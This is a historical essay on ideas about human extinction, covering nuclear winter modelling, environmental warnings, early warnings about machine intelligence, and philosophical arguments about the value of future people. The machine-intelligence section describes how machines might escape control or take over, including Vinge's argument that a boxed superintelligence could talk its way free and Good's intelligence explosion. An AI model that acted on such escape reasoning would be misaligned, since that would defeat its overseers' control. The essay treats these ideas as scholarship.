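In the early 1980s some atmospheric scientists came to think that smoke from a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions or fallout. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) described how his group reached this view. He and two NASA scientists, James Pollack and Brian Toon, had calculated how much the dust from a large volcanic eruption should cool the Earth. Their answers, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. The three then joined Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years, and applied the same methods to nuclear war.

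Nuclear explosions ignite cities and forests, and the fires can merge into firestorms that send up huge plumes of smoke. Sunlight warms the soot, which heats the surrounding air, and the rising air carries the soot higher. Rain soon washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. According to Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Winter*, strong westerly winds would spread several hundred million tons of smoke into a belt around the Northern Hemisphere. The soot absorbs sunlight, leaving the ground below dark and cold. Crops freeze or fail to ripen, and people starve, even in countries that took no part in the war.

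Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan published their results in *Science* in December 1983, in a paper also titled *Nuclear winter*. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, used the year's average sunlight, and handled land and ocean separately. In many of the simulated wars of several thousand megatons, smoke and dust encircled the Earth within one to two weeks, average light fell to a few per cent of normal, and temperatures on land could drop to between −15 and −25°C. Even a war of 100 megatons could have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities, because the effect on climate depends on how much burns and only indirectly on the explosive yield. Sagan, who also counted the future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, concluded in a second essay that year that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their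 existing size.

Critics said, with good reason, that the study overstated the cooling. It modelled a single column of air, without the oceans' warming effect on nearby land, winds that would leave gaps in the smoke, or seasons that would distinguish a war in July from one in January. In 1986 the climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that three-dimensional models gave a milder result, closer to autumn than to winter, though still dangerous for agriculture. The original five, including Turco and Toon, returned to the subject in 1990 in *Climate and Smoke*. They summarised their earlier projections as an average land cooling of 10 to 25°C, with 30 to 35°C in the interiors of continents, and explained that they had offered these as first-order estimates.

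Later models have again supported much of the original prediction. In 2019 Joshua Coupe and colleagues simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found summer temperatures below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, calls this simulation a replay of the 1983 study. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models and estimated that famine after such a war could kill more than five billion people.

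These results depend on how much soot the modellers assume, which is harder to establish than the cooling it would cause. Nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn or how much of the smoke would reach the stratosphere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress had ordered, identified major uncertainties at every stage from the explosions to the harm to society. Its committee recommended systematic comparisons between models and did not assess fallout. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee also wanted researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes, although the extreme cases matter most to anyone interested in extinction.

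Famine on that scale would be the worst catastrophe in history, but it would leave billions of people alive. In a 1983 companion paper, twenty biologists and other scientists, with Paul Ehrlich as lead author, wrote only that they could not exclude human extinction after a large nuclear war. Four decades of modelling have made the famine more credible but have done little to settle whether anyone would survive it.

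### Pesticides, population and the limits to growth

Ehrlich was already famous for warning about population growth. Concern about the environment had grown alongside concern about the bomb since 1948, when the ecologist William Vogt and the conservationist Fairfield Osborn published books on population growth and soil erosion. Beard and Torres count these among the earliest book-length studies of how civilisation might collapse, and add that racial prejudice and colonial interests run through them. Like the eugenicists between the wars, some people who feared for humanity's future cared much more about some groups of people than others.

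In *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides, the marine biologist Rachel Carson called the contamination of the environment the central problem of the age, "along with the possibility of the extinction of mankind by nuclear war". The parallel was partly biological, since Muller had shown that radiation alters genes and Carson feared that chemicals such as DDT could also reach the germ cells and damage heredity. Her main evidence, though, concerned harm to wildlife and human health that fell well short of extinction.

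Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) was the least successful as a forecast. It opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines occurred, but harvests grew faster than the Ehrlichs had expected, and deaths never reached that scale.

For *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model of the world that linked population, industrial output, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. If past trends continued, population and industry in the model overshot what the planet could support and collapsed before 2100. Economists objected that the modellers had given too little weight to prices and new technology, which lead people to use less of a scarce resource or find a substitute. The modellers replied that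 they were exploring how such a system tends to behave, not predicting dates. Even in their worst runs, a large human population remained.

These warnings came from biologists and systems modellers, who do not fit the usual account that philosophers, cosmologists and computer scientists founded the field. The Meadowses and Turco's group used computers but were not computer scientists. Among those who warned about nuclear weapons, Russell was a philosopher and Sagan an astronomer, but most of the others were physicists, chemists or geneticists. The usual account can be right only if the field began later, when someone considered these dangers together.

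### One danger at a time

The later date is defensible, because most of these scientists worked on the danger their training equipped them to see and had no term for what the dangers had in common. A few people came closer to a general view. The mathematician John von Neumann asked in a 1955 essay whether humanity could survive technology as a whole, and Isaac Asimov surveyed the possible catastrophes in 1979. In 1983 the philosopher John Somerville founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide, which also covered other threats to global existence. None of them created a research programme that compared the risks.

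The lack of a theory of extinction made little difference for most practical purposes. Diplomats could negotiate a test ban and regulators could restrict DDT without one. The lack mattered when someone had to decide how much risk to accept. Compton's figure of three in a million, if he ever gave it, was a private guess, and he had no established way to weigh everyone's death against the benefits of a weapon. More than half a century after the Berkeley meeting, Kent looked for a serious study of how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead, and found none.

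## Computer scientists and the machine that escapes control, 1950 to 2001

While physicists were warning about the bomb, a few mathematicians who worked with the first computers began to ask what would happen if a machine became more intelligent than its makers. They had much less evidence than the physicists, who had already exploded their weapon. No computer in 1950 could play chess well, so the mathematicians argued about what would follow if somebody managed to build a machine more intelligent than people.

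### Turing and the theological objection

In a paper for a philosophy journal, Alan Turing (1950), who had laid the theoretical foundations of computing, replaced the question of whether machines can think with what he called the imitation game. An interrogator types questions to a person and a machine, and tries to tell from the answers which is which. Turing then considered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. The first was the theological objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines.

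Turing rejected all of this, but he first answered it in theological terms. He thought the objection restricted God's omnipotence. God could give an elephant a soul if he wished, he argued, presumably along with a mutation that gave it a suitable brain, and the same was true of a machine. The engineers who built it would be usurping God's power to create souls no more than parents do when they have children. Turing then set the theology aside, writing that such arguments had a poor record and recalling the biblical verses that people had quoted against Copernicus in Galileo's time.

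Turing's reply shows at most that God could give a machine a soul, and a believer can accept this but doubt that God would. *God, souls, and Turing*, a later defence of the theological objection, argues that it is much stronger than Turing and most of his readers have supposed. But the dispute hardly affects whether machines are dangerous. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, just as chess programs pursue a win without any inner life. A theologian who denies that machines can think may still have good reason to fear one. The later warnings about machines were secular in the modest sense that they did not depend on beliefs about souls.

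The second objection Turing considered was that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He called this the "heads in the sand" objection. He suspected that it and the theological objection both appealed to people who wanted to believe that humans are necessarily superior and so in no danger of losing their commanding position. He did not say that the consequences would be harmless, but he thought the people who held this objection needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested they look for it in the transmigration of souls.

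The next year he described some of them. In a talk for a BBC radio programme, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he proposed building a fairly simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster would teach it through a typewriter keyboard and would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing thought that once machines could learn in this way, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. So at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He expected great opposition to building them, from intellectuals afraid for their jobs and from the religious, unless people had grown much more tolerant since Galileo's day.

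In an introduction to Turing's talk, the philosopher Jack Copeland explains that a panel discussed each week's presentation, and that its regulars included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. It is unclear how seriously Turing meant his last remarks. Copeland has called them comic-strip stuff, and others read them as satire on self-important intellectuals. Turing may well have been enjoying himself, but he did give reasons why machines might overtake people. He did not say whether it would be a disaster if machines took control, and in this talk he proposed nothing to prevent it. In another broadcast that year he mentioned switching off the power at strategic moments, and added that humanity ought to feel humbled even if that worked.

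Turing took the idea of a takeover from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. According to Taylor and Dorin, Butler read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand in 1859, and in 1863 he published a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) summarises the letter as arguing that machines evolve incomparably faster than living things and that, unless humanity abandons industry, people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Beard and Torres count the letter as the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines. Like Wells's essay on extinction, the letter applied Darwin's ideas to humanity's position among the species.

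### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science*, he attacked the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. If that were true, people could always foresee what a machine would do and step in to change it.

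Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple version scores each possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. The learning version stops from time to time to review the record of past games, works out which weights would have best matched the games won, and continues with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, and he could no longer predict its play even though he had written every rule.

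Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A machine acts on the purpose people give it, and people seldom state their purposes completely. This usually does little harm, because they see things going wrong and change course. But if the machine works faster than they can follow, or does something irreversible, they lose the chance to correct it. So they had better be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

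He gave two practical examples. In the first, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. In the second, a country trains a machine on war games to decide when to launch its missiles. If the rules for winning the game leave out something the country cares about, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Nobody could train the machine on real nuclear wars instead, since humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough experience.

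Wiener's best-known illustration came from "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs about a dried paw that grants three wishes. An English couple who acquire it wish for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him and that the company will pay them £200. They wish him back, hear his ghost knocking at the door, and use the third wish to send it away. Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it takes wishes literally, granting what people ask for whether or not it is what they should have asked for, and he expected learning machines to do the same.

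The story is more sinister than his argument requires. A holy man made the paw to show the folly of defying fate, so it is meant to punish whoever uses it. A factory has no such purpose, and most badly worded instructions will lead to unsold bottles rather than a death. Wiener needs only the weaker claim that a machine gives no weight to anything its instructions leave out, which is dangerous enough when the instructions concern nuclear war. His argument also does not require a machine smarter than people, since a machine can outpace its operators at a single task while remaining stupid at everything else.

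Wiener returned to the story of the monkey's paw in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God plays a game against the Devil, whom he made, and Wiener asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. The checkers program suggested that he can, and that he may lose. The golem of the title is the clay figure that Rabbi Löw of Prague is said to have brought to life. Wiener also called the use of automation for selfish profit or nuclear war by the names of two sins, sorcery and simony (the buying and selling of church offices and their sacred powers).

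Wiener's argument was still secular. He proposed to study knowledge, power and worship as facts, "quite apart from an accepted theology", and said that his moral point held whether or not his readers believed in God. Without Job, the golem and the sorcerers, the problem of the badly stated purpose is the same one he had described in *Science*. The stories helped him explain it and suggested that people had long known the danger of getting exactly what they asked for.

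The book also contains a passage that comes close to the later idea of existential risk. Engineers use "failsafe" designs, which make a device fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought this worked only against dangers that somebody had already recognised. He thought only a careful study of society would reveal, in time, a remote danger that might exterminate the human race. He considered machines a lesser danger than overpopulation, which he called in the same book by far the most serious one facing mankind at that moment. He also thought people could manage the machines if they stayed involved instead of waiting for a finished result, for instance by having a human expert judge and correct a translating machine's work.

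### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a British statistician, had worked with Turing on German codes and talked with him about intelligent machines. In 1959 he gave a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, in which he said that a good enough machine could design a better one and that an "explosion" would then occur. Whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the matter, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He developed the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which became the standard statement of it. The argument has four steps:

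1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. His argument starts from a definition of such a machine, which does not show that anyone can build one. To argue that it could be built, he relied on a guess about cost. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could make it ultraintelligent for twice the money. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had credited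 Turing's paper with disposing of many philosophical objections to machine intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Suppose engineers have built the best machine they can. If it is a better designer than they are, it ought to be able to improve on their best work, which is itself. The improved machine is a better designer still, and so on. This is a fairly strong reason to expect some improvement in each round, but even this reasoning has a gap. Good compares the machine with any one man, but large teams design computers, using the work of whole industries. A machine could surpass every individual engineer without surpassing all of them together. A defender can answer that people could make as many copies of the machine as they can afford and have a team of machines.

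The more serious difficulty is that endless improvement does not have to add up to much. Let the first redesign raise the machine's ability by *g*, on some scale, and let each later gain be *r* times the one before. After *n* rounds the total gain is

*g*(1 − *r*ⁿ) ÷ (1 − *r*), when *r* is not equal to 1.

Suppose *g* is 10 points. If *r* is one half, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and no machine is ever more than 20 points above the first, even though each one designs a better one. If *r* is 1.1, fifty rounds add about 11,600 points. If *r* is 1, each round adds the same amount, so progress is steady rather than explosive. Good's argument therefore requires each gain to make the next one at least as large, or quicker to reach. Even a machine that can design its successor in an afternoon may have to wait months for a factory to build it.

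Whether returns to better design grow or shrink is an empirical question that a definition of intelligence can't answer. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, brought leading researchers together to discuss the field's long-term future. According to Pueyo, they seem to have assumed that machines would eventually reach human-level intelligence, but they were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and some wanted more research on it. Because the technology has progressed since then, their scepticism is poor evidence about the present.

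Good concluded that the machine would be humanity's last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice about controlling it. Wiener had seen a similar difficulty in slavery, where a master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient but cannot have both completely. Many later writers leave out Good's condition. *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, published by MIRI, an institute that studies how to keep such machines safe, quotes Good's paragraph but stops just before the condition.

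Writers also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a book extract, the filmmaker James Barrat suggests that Good had the arms race and other large problems in mind and hoped that better thinking would solve them. In 1998, in a biographical note written for an award ceremony but apparently not read out there, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in that sentence should be "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

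Good's argument about machines does not depend on whether God exists. He called himself an atheist, though a cautious one. Barrat reports that late in life Good raised his probability that God exists from zero to 0.1, because new evidence can never change a probability of zero.

### Vinge, the Extropians and the Singularity Institute

Turing, Wiener and Good did not start a research programme. Good's 1970 paper on the social effects of computers was briefly famous, but apparently nobody cited its discussion of superintelligent machines until Muehlhauser and Salamon did in 2012. The idea reached a new audience through science fiction and the internet.

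Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 1993 talk at a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He took the word "singularity" from John von Neumann, who, according to a colleague's 1958 account, had talked about accelerating progress and a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. He himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he quoted Good's paragraph to explain how it would come about.

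Vinge did not believe people could keep such a mind locked up. He asked his audience to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set them free. The argument uses Wiener's point about speed and raises a problem for Good, who had hoped to get advice from the machine on how to control it. Vinge also thought competition would drive the work forward even if every government feared it.

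The Extropians also took up the subject. They were transhumanists, people who hold that humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits. The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell started a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988, and an email list followed in 1991. Its subscribers discussed life extension, digital money, space settlement, intelligent machines and the molecular engineering that Eric Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation*. More's *Extropian Principles* put reason above blind faith and questioning above dogma. In a 1990 essay, he wrote that religion had given people meaning and structure but had held humanity back, and he offered transhumanism as the alternative. Proposing that transhumanism take over part of religion's role made it easier for later critics to compare the singularity with the rapture.

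The Extropians were mostly optimists, and their list was more a place where people kept talking about superintelligence than a movement to prevent disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky joined it in the 1990s as a teenager. He had no degree and was self-taught in artificial intelligence. At first he wanted to bring about the singularity as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the development of AI.

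He soon changed his mind. In 2001 the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI*, a long study of how to give a machine benevolent goals. Such a study makes sense only if intelligence does not produce those goals by itself. Pueyo's chronology lists friendly AI as the institute's main goal from its foundation, which merges two stages that were only about a year apart. Yudkowsky had arrived at something close to Wiener's problem of the badly stated purpose, but a mistake would do far more harm with the kind of machine Good had described. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues begin with Good's paper and state the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

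The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky had set it up to accelerate AI development, but by 2024 it had concluded that further development would lead by default to human extinction, and it was calling for an international agreement to halt work on machines smarter than people.

### Professors and programmers

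In this case, scholars did originate the ideas behind the study of existential risk. Turing, a reader at the University of Manchester, published in *Mind*; Wiener, a professor, in *Science*; and Good, an established statistician, in an academic series on computing. But the subject was a side interest for all three, and they left no students or laboratories to carry on the work.

Some academics remained interested in the subject in the 1990s. Vinge had a university post, and Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote books about machines succeeding humanity. Yet most of the discussion took place on email lists among programmers, writers and students, and the first organisation to work on the subject full-time had no university backing. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy alarmed a wide readership with an article in the magazine *Wired* rather than an academic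 journal.

The programmers did not inherit the early papers as a scholarly tradition either, and the lineage from Turing to the Singularity Institute is partly the work of people who later looked for their predecessors. The programmers knew Good through Vinge, but they seem to have reached much of Wiener's argument independently and found him later. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, remarks on how strongly the 1960 article overlaps with what the forum's members had been discussing. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of early warnings for the same forum, including Turing's broadcast and Good's IBM lecture.

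Because the list operated outside universities, its arguments did not go through anonymous peer review, and few specialists in computing or economics bothered to criticize them. The weak point in Good's fourth step therefore got less scrutiny than it deserved. One advantage was that nobody on the list had to persuade a department that superintelligence was a respectable subject at a time when most AI researchers were struggling with much more modest problems.

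"Secular" therefore fits this part of the history better than "scholarly" does. The professors' arguments required no religious premise, and the programmers who adopted them rejected faith outright. The two groups overlapped somewhat, however. Nick Bostrom, for example, posted to the Extropian list in the 1990s while writing a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics.

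## Philosophers on why extinction would be a special loss, 1874 to 2003

The scientists who warned about bombs and machines assumed that human extinction would be terrible, but few explained how much worse it would be than a disaster that left some people alive. A few moral philosophers did, and they concluded that most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future. Their arguments gave people a reason to study extinction separately from other catastrophes.

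### Sidgwick on celibacy

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone affected. In *The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick, 1907), the final edition of a book first published in 1874, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that for a utilitarian a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Nobody in this example dies early, so the crime consists entirely of preventing the happiness that future people would have had.

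Sidgwick used celibacy as an example to work out when a person may do something that would be disastrous if everybody did it, not to warn anyone. He thought celibacy permissible because so few people would choose it, and he noted that the population was thought more likely to grow too fast than to shrink.

Sidgwick's verdict also depended on what he called the commonly accepted belief that human happiness is superior to that of other animals. He thought utilitarians should count the pleasure of every sentient being, so a utilitarian who believed that the misery people cause other animals outweighs people's own happiness would have to reach the opposite conclusion.

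Sidgwick's reasoning does not rely on God. He knew that many religious people regard God's will as the highest reason for doing anything, but he warned that bringing it into ethics tends to confuse what is with what ought to be.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The comparison that most later writers start from comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Near the end of his book, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

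1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war in which 99% of people die.
3. A nuclear war in which everyone dies.

Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. Judged by deaths alone, it is the first. The world had about 4.8 billion people in 1984, so the second outcome would kill about 4.75 billion and the third only 48 million more. Parfit believed that most people would agree with this ranking, but he thought the second difference "very much greater".

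His reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the survivors of the second outcome could still have nearly all of civilised history ahead of them. Parfit wrote that if this whole possible history were a single day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to about 0.4 seconds of a day.)

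Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the vast amount of happiness lost. He attributed to Sidgwick the view that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime, a slight stretch of Sidgwick's remark about celibacy. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world. They would regret losing the highest achievements of these kinds, which they expect in future centuries.

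The comparison assumes that the survivors recover. Let *F* be the value of humanity's long future, and suppose that peace would secure it. Let *q* be the chance that the survivors of the 99% war eventually rebuild and go on to have that future. If *F* is so large that the deaths themselves hardly affect the sum, then

loss from peace to the 99% war = (1 − *q*)*F*

further loss if everyone dies = *qF*

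With *q* at 0.9, the second loss is nine times the first. The two are equal when *q* is 0.5. Below that, the first loss is greater, and Parfit's own reasoning would support the ranking he rejected. How special a loss extinction would be therefore depends partly on whether 48 million people scattered across a ruined planet could start again, which is a question for agronomists and historians as much as for philosophers.

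Parfit was right about public opinion, at least when people answer without much prompting. In a 2019 paper, the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people in Britain and the United States to make a version of his comparison. Most thought the first difference was greater, though more agreed with Parfit when the experimenters drew attention to the long-term consequences.

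Other philosophers had the idea before Parfit. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* lists Gregory Kavka and R. I. Sikora, both writing in 1978, among those who explain the badness of extinction by the number of good lives it would prevent. But Parfit had more influence on the people who later built the field, including SJ Beard, the historian of existential risk studies. According to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, Beard chose a doctoral topic from the chapters on future generations in Parfit's book and entered the field by applying for a job in population ethics at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

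### The youngest of the sciences

After discussing nuclear war in the book, Parfit asked which of the arts and sciences had the most room for progress, and he answered non-religious ethics.

Parfit argued that very few people had ever made non-religious ethics their life's work. From before modern times he suggested only the Buddha, Confucius and a few Greeks and Romans, and from later centuries he named David Hume and Sidgwick. The atheists who became professional moral philosophers after Sidgwick mostly studied the meaning of moral words and whether moral claims can be objective, rather than which acts are right. Parfit thought that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. He blamed religion for the delay: "Belief in God, or in many gods, prevented the free development of moral reasoning." Because open disbelief by a majority was so recent, he thought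 nobody could yet tell whether people would come to agree about ethics as they do about mathematics, and that it was reasonable to have high hopes.

Most of the scientists who warned about extinction had simply left God out. Parfit thought that moral thinking without God had barely begun, and that a nuclear war would cut it short, among other things. His argument ties the value of human survival to secular moral inquiry more closely than any earlier text in the field.

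But the history in the passage is doubtful. Sidgwick, its main modern figure, learned much from clergymen. *The Methods of Ethics* refers repeatedly to Joseph Butler, a bishop, and connects utilitarianism with another bishop, Richard Cumberland, who made the common good of all rational beings the ultimate end. Parfit also called Sidgwick an atheist, which is too simple. Sidgwick resigned a college fellowship in 1869 because he could no longer affirm the doctrines of the Church of England, but he kept hoping for evidence of life after death and became the first president of the Society for Psychical Research.

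The comparison of the three outcomes also does not depend on the passage. A Christian could accept every step of the comparison and also look forward to centuries of progress in moral theology. Parfit's own life more closely resembled his account of ethics. According to Dancy's *Derek Parfit* (2020), all four of Parfit's grandparents were missionaries, and his parents were medical missionaries in China who lost their faith when he was very young.

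### Counting people who do not exist yet

Parfit gave no figure for the number of future people, but Carl Sagan had published one the year before. Some people had argued that a war killing everyone would be only about ten times as bad as one killing several hundred million. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay on the policy implications of nuclear winter, Sagan (1983) replied that anyone who insists on measuring extinction in numbers should include the people who would never be born.

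Sagan assumed that the population would stay constant at about 5 billion, that people would live for about 100 years, and that humanity would last ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. Ten million years contain 100,000 such lifetimes, so 500 trillion people would be still to come, a million times the death toll of a war that kills 500 million. He wrote that one could also count the loss of science and culture, of what evolution had produced on Earth, or of the meaning our ancestors' lives had gained from what they did for later generations.

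In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper in a journal of utilitarian studies, Nick Bostrom dropped the assumption that people would stay on Earth. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ could be alive at once. If they each lived for 100 years, one century would contain 200 million times as many people as Sagan had counted in ten million years.

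Bostrom's larger figure counts simulated minds instead of biological people. He used estimates that engineers with very advanced technology could extract 10⁴² operations per second from a star's energy and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Dividing the first by the second gives 10²⁵ simulated minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster. This calculation assumes much more than Sagan's did, namely that interstellar settlement is possible, that a computer simulation of a brain has experiences, and that those experiences are good on balance.

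Bostrom advised utilitarians to put safety ahead of speed, although each second's delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 30 trillion lives even if all the people are biological. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose about 1% of a billion-year future, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. Cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about ten million years. The argument later became central to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

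All these sums give a distant life the same weight as a present one. Economists often discount future benefits by some percentage a year. Even at 1% a year, Sagan's 500 trillion future people count for about as much as 5 billion born today. Parfit had attacked this practice in an appendix to his book. He wrote that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts at a rate of so many per cent per yard, and he found a discount for time no better justified. He accepted that a distant effect may matter less because it is less likely to happen.

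That concession matters because a constant risk of extinction shrinks the expected future exactly as a discount rate does. If humanity faces a 1% chance of dying out every year, the expected number of future births in Sagan's model is again about 5 billion. The huge totals require the danger to fall to almost nothing and stay there. The philosopher Nick Beckstead dealt with this by assuming at least a 1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it lasts for 100 trillion. Multiplying these gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years, as Hear This Idea explains. Nearly all of that expected length comes from a one-in-10,000 possibility, and both percentages are guesses.

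Adding up happiness has another awkward consequence, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If only the total matters, then for any population of very happy people, some far larger population whose lives are all barely worth living would be better. Parfit could not accept this and looked for a theory that would avoid it, which he called Theory X. He admitted that he had not found one, so although he did more than any other philosopher to make the loss of future lives seem important, he had no settled account of how to count them.

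### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson published the main objection to counting future lives in a 1967 paper, before most attempts to count them. He argued that utilitarians had misunderstood their own theory. Their duty is to make people happy, and a person has to exist before anyone can owe them happiness. Narveson later wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, parents who decide against a third child do not wrong the child they never have. By the same reasoning, everyone alive could freely choose to have no children, which Sidgwick considered the greatest crime, without wronging anyone.

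On Narveson's view, a nuclear war that kills everyone is still wrong because of the deaths, but there is no reason to think the last 48 million deaths special. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls such positions equivalence views because they hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of dying out. The opposing further-loss views hold that something else is lost as well.

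Non-utilitarians can reach a similar result. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, applied this test to four possible reasons against extinction and accepted two: the pain and death of existing people, and the psychological trauma they would suffer. The rejected reasons were that future people would never be born and that rational life and civilisation would be lost.

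Parfit answered this sort of objection by considering whether being created can benefit someone. The objector says that a benefit must leave a person better off than they would otherwise have been, and that people who never exist are not badly off. Parfit pointed out that a strict version of this test also causes trouble for the claim that saving a life benefits the person saved. If no one can be worse off by being dead, then someone who saves a drowning child has not benefited the child. Most of us would sooner relax the test than believe that, and Parfit saw no reason to relax it for saving a life but not for starting one. Coming into existence may be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for them.

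He claimed only that this belief is defensible. It also gives limited support to the case against extinction, since Parfit agreed that never being born is no misfortune for anybody. At most, it establishes that extinction would prevent an enormous number of benefits, and Narveson could still deny that anyone has a duty to provide them. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, go further and challenge the assumption that nonexistence cannot harm merely possible people.

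Parfit's work on how our choices affect who exists poses a more damaging problem for Narveson. Suppose a government adopts a risky nuclear energy policy. The policy changes where people live and whom they meet, so after a few centuries nobody alive would have existed without it. If buried waste then escapes and kills thousands of people, the policy has been worse for none of them, provided their lives were worth living. Nearly everyone would still call it a bad policy. Morality must therefore depend on something besides whether particular people are made worse off, though it does not follow that creating more happy people is good.

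Narveson's neutrality is also hard to reconcile with another common belief, that it is wrong to create a child who will only suffer. Any long human future will contain some miserable lives. If those lives count against the future and the happy ones count for nothing, a painless extinction would be an improvement. Anyone who wants to keep the neutrality and avoid this conclusion needs some other reason for humanity to continue.

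### Schell on the common world

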